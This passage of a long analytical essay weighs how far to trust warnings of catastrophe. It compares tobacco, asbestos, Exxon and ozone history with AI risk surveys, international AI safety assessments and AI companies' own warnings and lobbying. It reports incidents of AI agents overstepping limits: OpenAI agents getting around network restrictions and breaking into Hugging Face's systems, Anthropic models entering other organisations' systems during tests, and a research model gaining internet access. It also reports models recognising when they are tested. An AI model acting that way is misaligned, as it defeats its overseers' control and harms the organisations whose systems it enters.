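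Two months and $20,000 would not be enough to review 200 warnings. Even at eight hours each, the work would take 1,600 hours, so the budget would pay only $12.50 an hour to people who must read old toxicology papers and settle disputes about them. With several times that budget, a small team could probably produce a better sample than either side has now.

### From health scares to catastrophes

Even a very good dataset would probably contain few warnings of human extinction and none that came true. Mazur's cases concern substances and devices that might injure or kill some of the people exposed to them. Warnings about much larger disasters may come true less often, since very large disasters are rarer than small ones. His 58 percent is therefore a poor starting point for judging warnings of AI catastrophe. A figure of almost zero taken from lists of failed apocalypses is also a poor starting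 point, because those lists have selection bias too and mix religious prophecies with technical arguments.

The rarity of true warnings also limits how much any trait can help identify them. Suppose one in 1,000 warnings of catastrophe is true. A trait that appears in 60 percent of true warnings and 20 percent of false ones raises the probability that a warning is true only from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. A trait found in 90 percent of true warnings and 1 percent of false ones raises it to about 8 percent. An 8 percent chance of a disaster that might kill millions would be alarming, even though about eleven in twelve warnings with that trait would be false.

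People who see many false alarms can stop responding to any of them, as happened in the town of Walkerton, Ontario. For years, tests of its treated drinking water repeatedly found bacteria that suggested poor disinfection, but nobody made the necessary improvements. In May 2000, manure from a nearby farm contaminated a well after heavy rain. Seven people died and more than 2,000 fell ill. Most of the earlier results had probably not meant that an outbreak was close, but they were still worth acting on because better disinfection cost little compared with the harm it could prevent.

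Mazur's finding that publicity is not a reliable sign of whether a warning is true or false probably applies to AI as well as to food additives. The amount of coverage depends on editors and readers, who probably respond to frightening stories in much the same way whatever the danger is. The advantage of a conventional scientific source is less certain to apply to AI. Toxicologists have established ways of testing whether a substance harms animals or people, and colleagues can repeat the tests. A respected institution adds less credibility to a warning when its researchers have no comparable way to test the central claim.

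Health cases are also a poor guide to how much harm a wrong decision about AI could do. Hansen and Tickner found that the four false positives cost mainly money, apart from the injuries and deaths caused by the swine flu vaccine, and that alternatives reduced the damage. Saccharin's warning label gave companies a reason to develop other sweeteners, and food producers who could not use irradiation could improve their hygiene. They add that regulators can quickly notice and reverse a mistaken precaution, although the saccharin label lasted for more than twenty years. A long halt to advanced AI could do far more harm than any of these measures, for example by delaying medical treatments, and ignoring a true warning could do far more harm than any neglected hazard on the agency's lists.

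## Expert agreement as a sign that a warning is true

In Mazur's sample of public alarms, scientists at established institutions were right more than twice as often as other people who gave warnings. A reader who can't judge the evidence might also ask whether most scientists in the field agree. Scientists did eventually agree about tobacco, asbestos, lead, ozone and climate, and they were right each time. But these cases are famous because the warnings were right. Agreement also came slowly in these cases.

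### From warning to agreement

| Claim | First serious warning | Broad scientific agreement | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking causes lung cancer | 1950, the British and American patient studies | 1964, the US Surgeon General's report | 14 |
| Asbestos scars workers' lungs | 1898, Lucy Deane's report | 1930, Merewether's survey | 32 |
| Asbestos causes cancer | 1938, three German papers | 1964, an international conference in New York | 26 |
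| Lead from gasoline harms the public | 1925, the Washington conference | 1991, a much lower official limit for lead in children's blood | 66 |
| CFCs are destroying ozone | 1974, Molina and Rowland | 1988, the panel of over 100 scientists | 14 |
| Fossil fuels are warming the climate | 1965, President Johnson's advisers | 2001, the third IPCC report | 36 |

The median wait is 29 years, though most of these dates are debatable. The wait for tobacco would be 11 years longer if counted from Müller's 1939 German study. For ozone, the US National Academy of Sciences accepted the basic chemistry within two years, but evidence that the loss had begun took longer.

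Governments that waited for experts to agree usually waited too long. The two best outcomes came when governments acted before experts agreed. The EPA ordered cuts to lead in gasoline 18 years before the date the table gives for agreement, and countries signed the Montreal Protocol six months before the ozone panel reported.

### How scientists came to agree

In each case researchers reached the same answer by methods with different weaknesses. For smoking, the methods were interviews with patients, the long study of British doctors and experiments on animals. Ten more sets of interviews would have added much less evidence, because they would have shared the same weaknesses.

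Scientists also tested the rival explanations, which failed. Fisher's proposed gene was too weak to account for lung cancer, and winds could not explain the chlorine measurements over Antarctica. The main rival explanation for climate change was a brighter sun, which should warm the stratosphere as well as the ground. Extra carbon dioxide should warm the ground but cool the stratosphere, and satellite and balloon measurements showed that the stratosphere had cooled.

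Formal panels then combine the existing evidence. Their members have to read work from outside their own specialities and decide what they will sign. The tobacco industry could veto candidates for the Surgeon General's committee, which made it hard to call the committee's verdict partisan. IPCC authors must answer every reviewer's comment, and governments approve the summary line by line. This procedure favours cautious statements, which may be one reason the IPCC has tended to underestimate sea level rise.

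### Counting papers on climate

Climate is the one case in which researchers have measured agreement directly, by sorting published papers.

In 2004 the historian Naomi Oreskes read 928 abstracts from 1993 to 2003 that matched the phrase "global climate change". Three-quarters accepted, openly or by implication, that people were causing recent warming. The rest took no position, and none disagreed. The anthropologist Benny Peiser claimed to have found 34 that disagreed, but later withdrew all except one, which was not a peer-reviewed study. A better objection is that Oreskes counted papers about the effects of warming as accepting its cause, although their authors may have taken the cause for granted.

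John Cook and colleagues published a larger study in 2013. Volunteers rated 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 without seeing the authors' names:

| Position on human-caused warming | Share of abstracts |
|---|---|
| Endorsed it | 32.6% |
| Took no position | 66.4% |
| Rejected it | 0.7% |
| Uncertain | 0.3% |

The well-known 97 percent figure is the share of endorsements among abstracts that took a position. Cook's group also asked authors to rate their own papers. Only 1,200 of about 8,500 replied, but their ratings gave nearly the same result.

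The volunteers came from Cook's own website, which rebuts climate sceptics. The economist Richard Tol argued that the volunteers had made errors and that the true figure was nearer 91 percent. Cook's group replied that Tol's correction assumed about 300 rejecting papers that nobody could find. David Legates and colleagues objected that only 41 abstracts explicitly said people had caused most of the warming. This describes the abstracts fairly, but few authors restate what their readers already believe.

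In 2021 Mark Lynas and colleagues drew a random 3,000 papers from 88,125 climate papers published since 2012 and found four that were sceptical of human-caused climate change. They found 28 in a keyword search of the whole set. They concluded that agreement exceeded 99 percent. For their headline figure they counted papers that took no position as part of the consensus, which is too generous, but leaving those papers out still gives more than 99 percent.

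All three studies measured agreement on the cause of warming, not on how much harm warming would do, which is much harder to forecast. They were also published too late to help anyone decide in 1979 whom to believe.

### Early disagreement and mistaken agreement

A new warning lacks broad agreement almost by definition. Suppose that five years after being given, 5 percent of true warnings and 1 percent of false ones have the agreement of most experts. Then 95 percent of true warnings and 99 percent of false ones lack it, so the lack of agreement is hardly evidence against a warning. Suppose that after thirty years the figures are 80 percent and 5 percent. Then 20 percent of true warnings and 95 percent of false ones still lack agreement. The lack of agreement is now substantial evidence against a warning, because false warnings are nearly five times as likely as true ones to lack it.

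For AI, it is unclear when to start counting. Alan Turing said in 1951 that machines might one day take control, but systems capable enough to test the idea have existed for only a few years. The decades before that, when there was little to test, should not count heavily against the warning.

Experts have also agreed on warnings that turned out to be wrong. From 1968 the American Heart Association told people to eat no more than three egg yolks a week, because eggs are high in cholesterol and cholesterol in the blood contributes to heart disease. But for most people, eating cholesterol turned out to have little effect on the amount in the blood, and in 2015 the US government's advisers dropped their limit on dietary cholesterol. There was excellent evidence linking blood cholesterol to heart disease but much less that eating eggs raised blood cholesterol, and agreement on the first claim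 made the second look better supported than it was.

In 1976, by contrast, experts agreed on a precaution against swine flu while thinking that a pandemic would probably not come. President Ford asked a room of leading scientists, including the polio vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, whether anyone objected to vaccinating the country, and nobody did. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who later investigated the decision for the government, found that experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent.

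### Surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers give very different estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. In late 2023 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and colleagues surveyed people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. About 15 percent of those invited took part, or 2,778 people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that researchers received different versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

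| Version of the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second median should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause the outcome. Naming one way it could happen apparently made the outcome seem more likely. If changing the wording can double the median, the difference between 5 and 10 percent means little.

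The low response rate is another weakness. The organisers paid participants and revealed little about the subject beforehand, which should have reduced the overrepresentation of worried people. Still, nobody knows what the 85 percent who did not reply would have answered. Selection can have a large effect. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, its organisers asked the audience a similar question, and the median answer was about 50 percent.

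Expert opinion also depends on who counts as an expert. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups, conducted in 2012 and 2013, on how human-level AI would turn out in the long run. Participants from conferences on artificial general intelligence gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 24 percent, while the group drawn from the most-cited AI researchers gave it 8 percent.

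Experts in building AI have not necessarily studied how it might escape control. Severin Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. Only about a fifth had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may seek them out.

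Some advocates overstate the agreement in the surveys. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) asserts a "broad consensus" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. It mentions that 38 percent of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance, which means the other 62 percent gave it less. Researchers broadly agree that the risk is worth attention, but most think catastrophe is unlikely.

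### Three prizewinners and two sceptics

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, the basis of current AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Hinton's estimate of the chance of catastrophe as 10 to 20 percent, Bengio's as 20 percent and LeCun's as below 0.01 percent, a difference of at least a thousandfold. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports estimates as high as 70 percent from current and former AI company staff.

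Hinton's main argument is that there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Bengio worries that training can give AI agents goals that nobody intended. LeCun expects engineers to design systems with safe objectives and to correct faults as they go, as they did with aircraft. They disagree about what future systems will be like, so measuring present ones could not settle the whole dispute.

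These estimates are also not independent. Hinton said in 2024 that his own estimate of the risk was above 50 percent, but that he quoted 10 to 20 percent to allow for colleagues who thought it was lower. If many experts adjust in this way, their answers will cluster without any new evidence.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, decline to give a number. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways:

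1. From past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. Nothing in the past is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI.
2. From a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted small ones and understand the physics, but nobody has such a theory of AI.
3. From personal judgment, backed by a good record on other questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the third fails because you can learn almost nothing from a record about a forecaster's skill with very rare events. One forecaster might always know the true probability, while another is just as good but never goes below 1 percent. They calculate that telling the two apart by one common scoring rule would take around a hundred million forecasts, assuming the two forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, roughly 100,000 would be enough, but no one makes that many forecasts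 either.

This is a strong case against treating 5 percent as a measurement, but it applies equally to LeCun's 0.01 percent. A government can't avoid the problem by refusing to use numbers, because if it takes no special precautions, it is acting as though the risk were small.

### The gap between experts and forecasters

Professional forecasters give much lower estimates of the risk from AI than AI experts do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on political and economic questions, tried to persuade each other. The experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent, while the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. Hardly anyone changed their mind, even though the organisers paid people for being persuasive.

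Either group could be biased. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and they then spend their careers among others who think so. Superforecasters are used to questions on which very little changes from year to year, so they have usually been right to predict little change. That habit led them to underestimate AI progress. Their median date for an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030, but it happened in 2025. The experts came closer, but on a question about AI's abilities rather than its dangers.

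Other forecasters fall between the two groups. In March 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent on average, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated). The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the same people repeatedly, which can at least show who changes their mind when evidence arrives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends this as a partial remedy for the faults of single surveys.

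### Medians and mechanisms

Even a perfect survey would not show the kind of agreement that scientists reached about smoking or CFCs. Two fields of 100 experts could both have a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance of catastrophe, yet agree to very different degrees. In the first, everyone accepts the same chain of causes and thinks one unmeasured step has a 5 percent chance of happening. In the second, 45 experts think catastrophe is impossible, 45 give it a 50 percent chance, and 10 say 5 percent. Measuring the missing step would settle the question in the first field, but experts in the second don't agree on what to measure.

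The AI survey looks more like the second field. Its mean of 16.2 percent is more than three times its median, so a minority must have given very high answers. For example, if the lower half of respondents averaged 2 percent, the upper half averaged about 30 percent.

In 1976, estimates of eventual ozone loss also varied widely, from 2 to 20 percent, but chemists agreed on the reactions involved. They could therefore say which laboratory measurement would change the estimate, and in which direction. Experts can agree in this way on the causes of a danger while its consequences are still very uncertain. AI researchers have a median estimate but do not yet share an account of causes that would explain it.

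### Two international assessments

Two groups are now trying to do for AI what the IPCC does for climate. Governments commissioned the first after a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to its second report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues). Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China but not the United States, nominated advisers. Hinton and Narayanan were senior advisers and Kapoor was one of the writers, so the group includes people who disagree sharply about the risk of catastrophe.

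The UN General Assembly created the second group, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), and appointed its 40 members. The panel published a preliminary report in July. Members affirm "broad" agreement with the findings but don't have to endorse each one. The panel's remit excludes military uses of AI.

The two groups agree on a good deal:

- AI is improving faster than people's ability to test it.
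- Some models can tell when they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy.
- Nobody has a reliable method of keeping control of highly autonomous systems.
- Policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", since conclusive evidence may arrive too late to use.

Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion varies greatly on how likely AI is to escape control. The points on which experts agree do not amount to a prediction either. Xinhua (2026) reported that when the UN panel's report came out, Bengio said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. His statement concerns a lack of proof that AI is safe, whereas IPCC scientists agree on a finding, that people are warming the planet.

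Other reviews have reached similar positions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), evidence of the relevant abilities is growing, but current systems still lack what a full loss of control would require. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the case as weakly plausible and attributes this rating to immature testing rather than low risk.

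These conclusions are less independent than they look. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, two of its other members advised him on the earlier report, and the panel cites that report for the evidence dilemma. Agreement between the two committees is weaker evidence because they share people and sources.

In September the UN panel published a brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on an incident in which OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions during training and testing and broke into systems at another company, Hugging Face. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It accepted that people had neglected basic security, but was more concerned that the agents had pursued unintended goals.

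In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as an unexplained technical problem, and that the panel is opaque. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) had already complained that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it.

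Both explanations of the incident can be partly true, but if poor security was the whole problem, agents in well-secured systems should not keep looking for ways around their restrictions. If training gives them goals that conflict with their instructions, they should keep trying, and more capable agents should try more skilfully. Researchers can test for this behaviour without waiting for a catastrophe, much as the flights from Punta Arenas tested whether wind or chlorine was removing the ozone.

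## Who gives the warning: industries that denied hazards and AI companies that announce them

Much of what people know about AI agents breaking into other companies' systems comes from the companies that built the agents. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in. Veiga reports that Anthropic disclosed days later that three of its models had got into the systems of three other organisations during tests, and that Meta described a similar case in August. Makers of cigarettes and asbestos seldom volunteered information about the dangers of their products. Lawyers and journalists later obtained some of these manufacturers' private papers, so researchers can compare what the manufacturers wrote privately with what they told the public.

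### The Plaza Hotel meeting

In mid-December 1953, after newspapers had reported experiments linking smoking with cancer, the heads of nearly all the big American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. According to the firm's memos, quoted in PBS's *A Council of War*, the executives wanted a campaign that was "entirely 'pro cigarette' in nature", and the firm called the link with cancer "a serious problem of public relations".

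On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They told readers that authorities did not agree on the cause of lung cancer, that there was no proof smoking was one of the causes, and that the statistics could apply equally to many other aspects of modern life (text reprinted in *Jan. 4, 1954*). They also argued from past alarms, as AI sceptics do now. Critics had blamed tobacco for practically every disease for more than 300 years, they wrote, and "One by one these charges have been abandoned for lack of evidence." People had indeed made groundless charges against tobacco, but that did not show that Doll and Hill's figures were wrong.

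The companies promised to pay for research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, advised by scientists with no stake in the industry. Hill & Knowlton ran the committee from one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*.

The memos show what the executives wanted, but not whether they believed that smoking caused cancer. A February 1953 report by Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, is better evidence of that. Teague had reviewed the research for the company and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer.

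### "The less said about asbestos"

For years American asbestos companies persuaded juries that they had only recently learned of the danger. In 1978 Ron Motley, a lawyer for sick workers, found a list of exhibits from another case in a Newark court. It led him to a carton of papers that had belonged to Sumner Simpson, a former president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan (Claims Journal, *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets*, 2019).

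The Fifth Circuit's *Jackson v. Johns-Manville Sales Corp* (1985) describes three famous letters from 1935. On 25 September an editor of the trade magazine *Asbestos* reminded Simpson of his earlier requests to publish nothing about the hazards of asbestos dust. On 1 October Simpson wrote to Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at Johns-Manville, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are", and praised the magazine for not reprinting English articles on dust control. Two days later Brown agreed that publicity about asbestosis was against their interests. A judge who read the papers in 1978 found "a conscious effort by the industry" to play down the danger for fear of lawsuits, according to a news report of the time reproduced by Common Dreams (2024).

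The companies answered that they had no reason to think asbestos endangered shipyard workers such as James Jackson, who brought the 1985 case. The dispute was again over how far illness in factories could predict illness elsewhere. The letters show that the companies knew about asbestosis and tried to keep others from reading about it. They do not show that anyone in 1935 knew asbestos caused cancer or could harm people outside the factories, but the companies' secrecy made both of these dangers harder to discover.

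Such archives are also a biased sample, because they usually come to light after a product has hurt people who then sue. A company that rejects a false alarm rarely has to hand over its letters, so these archives cannot show how often a maker's denial is false. Newer archives may stay closed. Claims Journal reports that judges sealed evidence about public health and safety in about half of 115 of the largest American mass injury cases over twenty years.

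### Exxon's sixteen projections

Exxon's papers are unusual because they contain forecasts that researchers can score. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's researchers. Seven of the internal memos and five of the published papers contained a total of 16 temperature projections made between 1977 and 2003. The company's scientists produced 12 of the projections with their own models, usually together with academics, and took the other four from outside research.

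The scoring followed the method that Hausfather and colleagues had used for 17 academic and government projections, so the results are easy to compare:

| | Exxon | Academic and government |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the observed warming | 10 of 16 | 10 of 17 |
| Matched after allowing for forcing | 12 of 16 | 14 of 17 |
| Average skill, temperature | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Average skill, warming per unit of forcing | 0.67 | 0.69 |

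Exxon's projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about what happened. Of the six that got the temperature wrong, two were too warm and four too cool. The earliest, from 1977, did badly, scoring below zero once the researchers allowed for forcing. Exxon's scientists also expected human-caused warming to become detectable in 2000, give or take five years.

In 2000 Lee Raymond, the chief executive of ExxonMobil, wrote that nobody understood climate change well enough "to make reasonable predictions". The company's scientists had been publishing predictions for fifteen years. On television in 2005, Raymond spoke of natural influences on the climate, such as sunspots and the wobble of the Earth. His successor was still stressing uncertainty about the causes of climate change in 2013.

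*Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* (Paddison, 2023) reports an Exxon spokesman's response that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong. He said that the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and that it had made more than 50 peer-reviewed papers public. In 2019 Exxon won a case in New York over whether it had misled people about climate change. Two of the three researchers disclosed that they had given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies.

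Exxon is right that its scientists had no secret knowledge, since anyone could read five of the twelve documents in journals, and that nobody in 1982 could be certain a projection would prove accurate. But its answer does not explain why executives told the public that such predictions were impossible.

### Makers who announce the danger

DuPont called the case against CFCs unproven, and Kehoe demanded proof of actual harm from leaded gasoline. By contrast, in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

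The warnings of September 2026 went further. On the 8th Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. He accused them of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards self-improving AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he gave up his equity in Anthropic by leaving. He told her that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners.

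Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. Amodei then said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and called for the industry to slow down. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) noted that Amodei's plan was still to keep building.

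On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

AI companies' warnings can be read as statements against interest. Courts sometimes accept a second-hand statement because it would have harmed the person who made it, on the reasoning that people rarely say such things unless they believe them. If a cigarette company had announced in 1954 that its product caused cancer, hardly anyone would have suspected a trick. On this reading, the warnings should raise a listener's belief in the danger, and the comparison with tobacco, usually a reason to distrust companies, is a reason to believe these warnings.

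### Marketing, distraction and favourable rules

The comparison with cigarettes is weak in one respect, because causing cancer doesn't make a cigarette a better product, while an AI able to take over the internet could also do a great deal of paid work. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, builds on this in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He argues that companies worth a trillion dollars need to be selling something extraordinarily powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. He thinks the warnings can be sincere and still work as advertising, whether or not anyone intends it. Coxon had denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt.

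The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* makes a similar argument based on timing. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI, and 17 days later Anthropic raised $30 billion. Hubinger's post came weeks before the company was due to sell shares to the public. The timing proves little because Anthropic warns so often. If a company issues one prominent warning a month, more than half of its funding rounds will come within 17 days after a warning, even if investors never read the warnings. The magazine's better point is that Amodei's remedies, such as transparency laws and more research, seem modest for someone who thinks disaster may be a year or two away.

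Others think the warnings serve to distract people. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026), by Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, begins with the tobacco executives at the Plaza Hotel, who responded to evidence of present harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives found a new strategy, talking about enormous harms in the future. In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination, deepfakes and false information. That March Elon Musk and others called for a pause in training large models, but none of them observed it. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the extinction statement and praising the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up.

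This shows that politicians took up the new fear, but not that they dropped the old ones. The final AI Act kept rules on discrimination and deepfakes and added duties for the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the effect on the public in experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation.

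A third suspicion is that AI companies want regulation that suits them. Large companies can afford licences and audits that would ruin a small competitor, and any company may prefer mild rules to strict ones, as tobacco companies did. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 1989 planning document shows that tobacco companies knew their voluntary agreements on marketing and labelling did not work, but promoted them to avoid binding rules and gain access to governments.

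### Lovely's reply

The journalist Garrison Lovely disputed the marketing theory in The Obsolete Newsletter in 2024. He reasoned that if fear of extinction helped to sell AI, the richest technology companies should be spreading it, so he looked up what their leaders had said. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried". Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos thought it was overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia had gained more from AI than any other, compared AI to a microwave oven. Musk was the only current head of a very large technology company who had explicitly warned of extinction.

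Lovely also looked at the timing of the warnings. In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He became more optimistic as the company grew, and an essay he wrote in September 2024 did not mention extinction. Amodei had also begun to stress the benefits. If the warnings were a sales technique, we would expect both men to have used them more as their companies had more to sell.

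A reader objected that Altman's record also fits someone who used fear of AI to attract money and staff to an organisation founded in the name of safety, then stopped voicing that fear once it threatened profits. Lovely largely accepted that this might be true of some people, though he guessed that Altman had meant what he wrote in 2015. Altman gave that warning months before founding a company, so he may already have had something to sell. Turing's 1951 warning is a clearer example of a disinterested one, since he had no AI company to promote.

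In 2026, company leaders became more alarmed again just as they prepared to sell shares, which complicates Lovely's argument. But their models had also broken into real companies' systems that summer, so either the planned share sales or the break-ins could explain the timing.

### What the companies did

A company's response to regulation is better evidence of whether it fears catastrophe than its decision to keep building AI. Critics often say that anyone who truly feared extinction would stop, but a company that expects its competitors to continue may think that stopping alone would ruin it and make nobody safer. The New Republic concedes that a company that wanted to stop would lose its staff and investors. That reason doesn't apply to rules that bind every competitor, so a company that fears both catastrophe and falling behind should welcome them.

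By that standard the record is poor, though it differs between companies. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it. The Obsolete Newsletter lists Google, OpenAI and Meta among the bill's opponents. Meta had never claimed to be afraid, but the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement a year earlier. Anthropic asked for amendments that softened the bill, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed a milder law based on transparency. A company might support mild rules out of sincere concern or as part of the strategy in the tobacco document, so its support is weak evidence of either.

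OpenAI's opposition counts against the theory that it wanted strict rules to crush competitors, and fits better with the theory that it wanted weak rules. In June 2023, weeks after Altman signed the statement, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose systems such as its own out of the AI Act's high-risk category.

Before the 2026 congressional elections, the campaign group Leading the Future raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its donors included Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. That donation is some of the best evidence that Anthropic means what it says about regulation, since it could have spent the money on its products. Brockman's donation is hard to reconcile with great fear of an unregulated race.

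AI companies have a mixed record on pausing. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after one of its research models gained limited internet access. A pause like this delays a company relative to its competitors, but this one lasted only eleven days and OpenAI kept selling its existing products. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its leaders argued that stopping alone would not help if others continued, which may be true but was equally true when the company made the commitment.

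OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits is hard to judge for the same reason as Anthropic's support for transparency laws. A limit that applies to everyone would address the race, but it could also protect companies that are already ahead. A better test is whether OpenAI would accept outside checks and a limit low enough to delay its own next model.

### Harms that technology companies dispute

The contrast with tobacco also weakens when the alleged harm has already happened. Kayser-Bril points out that in a trial in early 2026 over whether social media companies had designed addictive products, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak. AI companies have begun to face similar cases. On 1 June Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to mass shootings and driven users to suicide. *The lawsuits that could give AI its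 Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) counts more than 20 other lawsuits against the company and reports that Character.AI, which makes chatbots with invented personalities, has settled. When the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, the company denied responsibility and blamed his misuse of the product.

A claim is not true just because a company denies it, and some of these claims may fail. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will have talked to many people who later harm themselves, whether or not it influenced them. Still, the same company warns that AI may threaten humanity and denies that its chatbot harmed a particular child. This fits the theory of distraction, but it also fits ordinary legal caution. Admitting responsibility for a death can cost a company a great deal of money, while nobody can sue over an extinction that has not happened. Warning of extinction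 therefore costs an AI company less than admitting the harm of smoking would have cost a cigarette company.

However, such warnings can bring political pressure on AI companies. After Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders pressed for a ban on superintelligence, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell".

Guest sees another resemblance to tobacco in technology companies' funding of academic researchers, who often fail to make the conflict of interest clear. This is a good reason to check who paid for a study, whether its findings are reassuring or alarming.

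### When a maker's warning is evidence

A maker's warning about its own product is weaker evidence of danger if makers would often give the same warning about a safe product. In an industry where warnings only lose customers, perhaps 10 percent of makers would warn if the danger were real and 0.5 percent if it were not, a likelihood ratio of 20. Someone who thought the danger 5 percent likely before the warning should then think it about 51 percent likely. In an industry where warnings also attract investors and staff, the figures might be 60 and 40 percent. The ratio would then be only 1.5, and the same person should raise their estimate from 5 percent to about 7 percent.

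A maker's denial is weak evidence that its product is safe. If 90 percent of makers deny the danger or stay silent when it is real, and 99.5 percent do so when there is none, either response lowers the probability of danger only from 5 percent to about 4.5 percent. A smoker who read the tobacco industry's "Frank Statement" in 1954 learned almost nothing from it about whether smoking causes cancer.

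AI probably lies somewhere between these two industries, and its position varies by company. Anthropic's founders were already worried about AI when they started the company, so they might well have issued warnings whatever their models did. A warning is more informative when it comes from someone who used to disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, had thought human-level AI was decades away, and changed his mind in 2023.

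A sincere warning shows what the speaker believes, but it is good evidence of danger only if the speaker is also in a position to know. Exxon's scientists could use physics to calculate the warming. AI companies can see what unreleased models do in tests, so when they report that a model broke out of its test environment, they are describing something they observed. They have no comparable way to calculate the chance of extinction, so Hubinger's 10 percent estimate deserves less weight than a report of an incident, however honest he is.

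### Departing staff and outsiders

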